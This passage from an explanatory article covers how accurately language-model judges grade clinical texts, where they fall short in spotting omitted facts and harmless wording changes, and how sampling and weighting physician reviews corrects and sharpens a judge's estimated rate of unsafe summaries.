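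A correlation of 0.69 means the judge's and experts' scores share about 48 percent of their variation. Correlation also doesn't measure consistent strictness or leniency, so a judge that scored every text one point too high could still correlate perfectly with the experts.

The choice of reference standard can make a judge look much better. One judge in the review agreed with at least one expert 83 percent of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51 percent of the time. When experts disagree, many different grades will match at least one expert's. Li and colleagues also warn that a judge from the same model family as the system under test may share its knowledge gaps and so miss its errors.

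#### Harmless changes

Many judges treat harmless differences in wording as errors. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 400 pairs of chest X-ray reports. In half the pairs, the second report had a clinically significant error, and in the other half it differed only in harmless ways. GPT-5.1 recognized 98.5 percent of the significant errors but classified only 42.5 percent of the harmless changes correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more balanced, at 91.5 and 84 percent.

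The researchers also split the task into two steps, with the model first listing the differences and then judging how serious each one was. This raised GPT-5.1's score on harmless changes to 69.5 percent but lowered Claude's to 51 percent, so instructions that work for one model may not suit another.

#### Missing facts

Language-model judges are much worse at detecting omissions than false content. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of visit notes, each with one sound note and one containing a single error. In 298 pairs, the flawed note left out a fact from the consultation, and in the other 202 it contained something false, either added or altered. They tested eight versions of a judge, all using the same GPT model, and measured how often each scored the flawed note below the sound one. Ties counted as half, so guessing would give 0.50. The results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for false content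 and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

An omission leaves a judge no words to point to, and the broad question "Is anything missing?" gives it nothing specific to look for. Results improved when the judge first listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note:

| Judge | Notes with an omission flagged | Sound notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best version that gave a score | 8.3% | 6.5% |
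| Yes-or-no verdict on accuracy and completeness, asked eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Lists the facts and checks each in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Lists and checks the facts in a single answer | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Even the last method missed nearly two thirds of the notes with omissions. The results for both methods that list facts may be slightly optimistic, because Fox and colleagues chose the rules for flagging a note after seeing the data. Some omissions were minor details that a concise note might reasonably leave out, but the best of the eight original versions did little better when the missing fact was critical (0.68).

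This helps explain the high agreement that Grolleau and colleagues found. Their physicians had already decided which facts had to be included, so the models only needed to check whether each was present.

The eight versions ran with the model's reasoning turned off, so they may have been weaker than a current judge. A Gemini model with some reasoning did somewhat better on single notes, but the gap between omissions and other errors remained. Fox and colleagues work for Composo, which runs such judges, so an independent replication would be valuable.

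#### Newer models

Bologna and colleagues tested newer judges, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, on 444 radiology reports. With the researchers' own prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 had a Kendall's tau of 0.463 with the experts' scores. GPT-5.6 Sol had 0.447, the same as GPT-4.1 mini, a much older and smaller model. Inconsistency in the experts' scores may limit how high any judge can score on this test, so similar results don't prove that the models are equally capable.

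More reasoning did not reliably help either. With an older prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 0.441 without reasoning to 0.200 at the highest reasoning setting, though a drop that large might partly reflect a technical problem, such as truncated answers. When the researchers planted errors in reports, the judges detected most of the false findings but undercounted omissions whenever a report had more than one. Stronger models have appeared since, but a team should test them separately on omissions before using them.

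### Correcting the judge's estimate

A judge that flags harmless changes overstates the number of bad texts, and one that misses omissions understates it. Researchers can correct for both if physicians also read a random subset of the texts:

> Corrected rate = judge's rate on all texts + average of (physician − judge) on the subset

Each verdict counts as 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. Suppose a judge flags 8 percent of 5,000 summaries as unsafe, and physicians read 300 of them, chosen at random:

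| | Judge says unsafe | Judge says safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician says unsafe | 18 | 15 | 33 |
| Physician says safe | 6 | 261 | 267 |
| Total | 24 | 276 | 300 |

The judge missed 15 unsafe summaries (5 percent of the 300) and wrongly flagged 6 (2 percent). The average difference is therefore +3 percentage points, which raises the rate from 8 percent to a corrected 11 percent.

The correction doesn't change the estimate here, because the physicians' own rate on the 300 is also 11 percent. It matters when the random subset contains too many bad summaries, which can easily happen. If the judge had flagged 30 of the 300 and made the same 21 mistakes, the physicians would have found 39 unsafe summaries, or 13 percent. The judge's results on all 5,000 would show that the subset was unusually bad, and the corrected rate would still be 11 percent.

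The corrected rate is therefore more precise:

> Variance = variance of the judge's verdicts / all texts + variance of the differences / subset

Here the variance is 0.0736 / 5,000 + 0.0691 / 300, so the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points. With the 300 physician readings alone, it would be √(0.11 × 0.89 / 300), or 1.8 points. Physicians would have to read about 400 summaries to reach 1.6 points without the judge.

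### Why the saving is modest

With the judge's grades added, the 300 physician readings are as informative as about 400 would be alone. The gain is only 100 readings because the judge makes too many mistakes. The differences between judge and physician have a variance of 0.069, not much less than the 0.098 for the physicians' labels, and they can be estimated only from the 300 readings. Having the judge grade a million summaries instead of 5,000 would therefore raise the equivalent number of readings only from about 400 to 425.

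At $21 per reading, 400 readings cost about $8,500. If the judge costs 3 cents per summary, the combined method costs about $6,550. The saving grows quickly with a better judge. A judge that wrongly passed 1 percent of all summaries and wrongly flagged another 1 percent would reduce the standard error to 0.9 points, making the estimate from 300 readings as precise as one from more than 1,100 readings without a judge.

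A poor judge can make the estimate worse. If it missed 5 percent and wrongly flagged 10 percent, the standard error would be 2.3 points, and the researchers would do better to ignore it. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) shows that a cheap judge helps only if its average squared error is smaller than the variance of the expert labels. With yes-or-no verdicts, the average squared error is the share of texts on which judge and physician disagree. In the example, that share has to stay below 9.8 percent.

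The limit becomes much stricter when unsafe texts are rare. If only 1 percent of summaries are unsafe, the judge's labels must differ from the physicians' labels on fewer than 1 percent of all summaries. A judge that wrongly flags 2 percent would be too inaccurate for this simple correction.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also derive the cheapest share of texts to send to the experts at random:

> Share = √[(judge's cost / physician's cost) × disagreement / (label variance − disagreement)]

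With the costs above, this is √[(0.03 / 21) × 0.07 / (0.098 − 0.07)], or about 6 percent, which is the 300 out of 5,000 in the example.

The correction applies only to the AI system, judge and kind of text in the sample. To compare two drafting systems, physicians need to read a random subset from each, since the judge may miss more errors in one system's drafts than in the other's. The correction also can't remove the physicians' own mistakes. If they overlook the same omissions as the judge, the corrected rate will still be too low.

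### Sending physicians the most informative texts

Physicians' readings are more useful on texts that the judge is likely to get wrong. Suppose the judge has low confidence on 1,000 of the 5,000 summaries and gets about 25 percent of those wrong. It gets only 2.5 percent of the other 4,000 wrong, so its overall error rate is still 7 percent.

The best plan is to choose each text with a probability proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error. The expected squared error is ten times as high for the uncertain summaries, so each should be about three times as likely to be read as each of the others. With 300 readings, roughly 125 would go to the uncertain summaries and 175 to the others.

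This sample no longer represents the whole set, so every difference needs a weight of 1 divided by the text's chance of selection. Each uncertain summary stands for 8 summaries, and each of the others for about 23:

| | Uncertain summaries | Other summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians read | 125 of 1,000 | 175 of 4,000 |
| Judge missed | 22 | 3 |
| Judge wrongly flagged | 9 | 1 |
| Net correction in the sample | 13 | 2 |
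| Net correction after weighting | 104 | 46 |

The weighted total is 150 of 5,000 summaries, or 3 percentage points, so the corrected rate is again 11 percent. Without the weights, the correction would be 15 of 300, or 5 points, and the researchers would report 13 percent. The standard error falls to about 1.3 points. Achieving that precision without the judge would take about 550 readings.

Every text must have some chance of selection, or nobody would discover the judge's confident mistakes. Many of these may well involve omissions, because a missing fact can't lower the judge's confidence if the judge doesn't detect that it's missing.

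Very small selection chances also let a single summary shift the estimate too much. If a summary has a 1 in 100 chance of selection, it gets a weight of 100, and a single missed error in it adds 2 points to the estimated rate. Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that models' estimates of their own uncertainty are imperfect and that researchers know little about a judge's errors at the start. A cautious team could choose half of the texts at random and use those readings to learn where the judge goes wrong before choosing the rest. The final weights have to reflect how the team chose each text.

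### Hiding the judge's grade from physicians

Physicians should grade each text before they see the judge's verdict. If they see "safe" first, they may search less carefully and miss an omission that the judge also missed. This would make the judge look more accurate than it is and bias the corrected rate toward the judge's uncorrected rate.

In the example, physicians found 15 unsafe summaries that the judge had missed and rejected 6 of its warnings. Suppose that the physicians see the judge's verdicts first and then find only 10 and reject only 3. The corrected rate falls from 11 to 10.3 percent, and the standard error falls from 1.6 to about 1.3 points. The smaller standard error makes the estimate look more precise even though it is less accurate, and no one could detect the problem from the data.

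Once physicians have submitted a grade, the software can show them the judge's comments and let them reconsider. As with discussions between readers, the researchers should store both the original and revised grades and measure agreement from the original. If they want to use the revised grades for the corrected rate, they should say so in the protocol and have physicians reconsider every text in the subset. Reopening only the cases where judge and physician disagree would mostly move the physicians' grades closer to the judge's, and would not correct errors that both missed.
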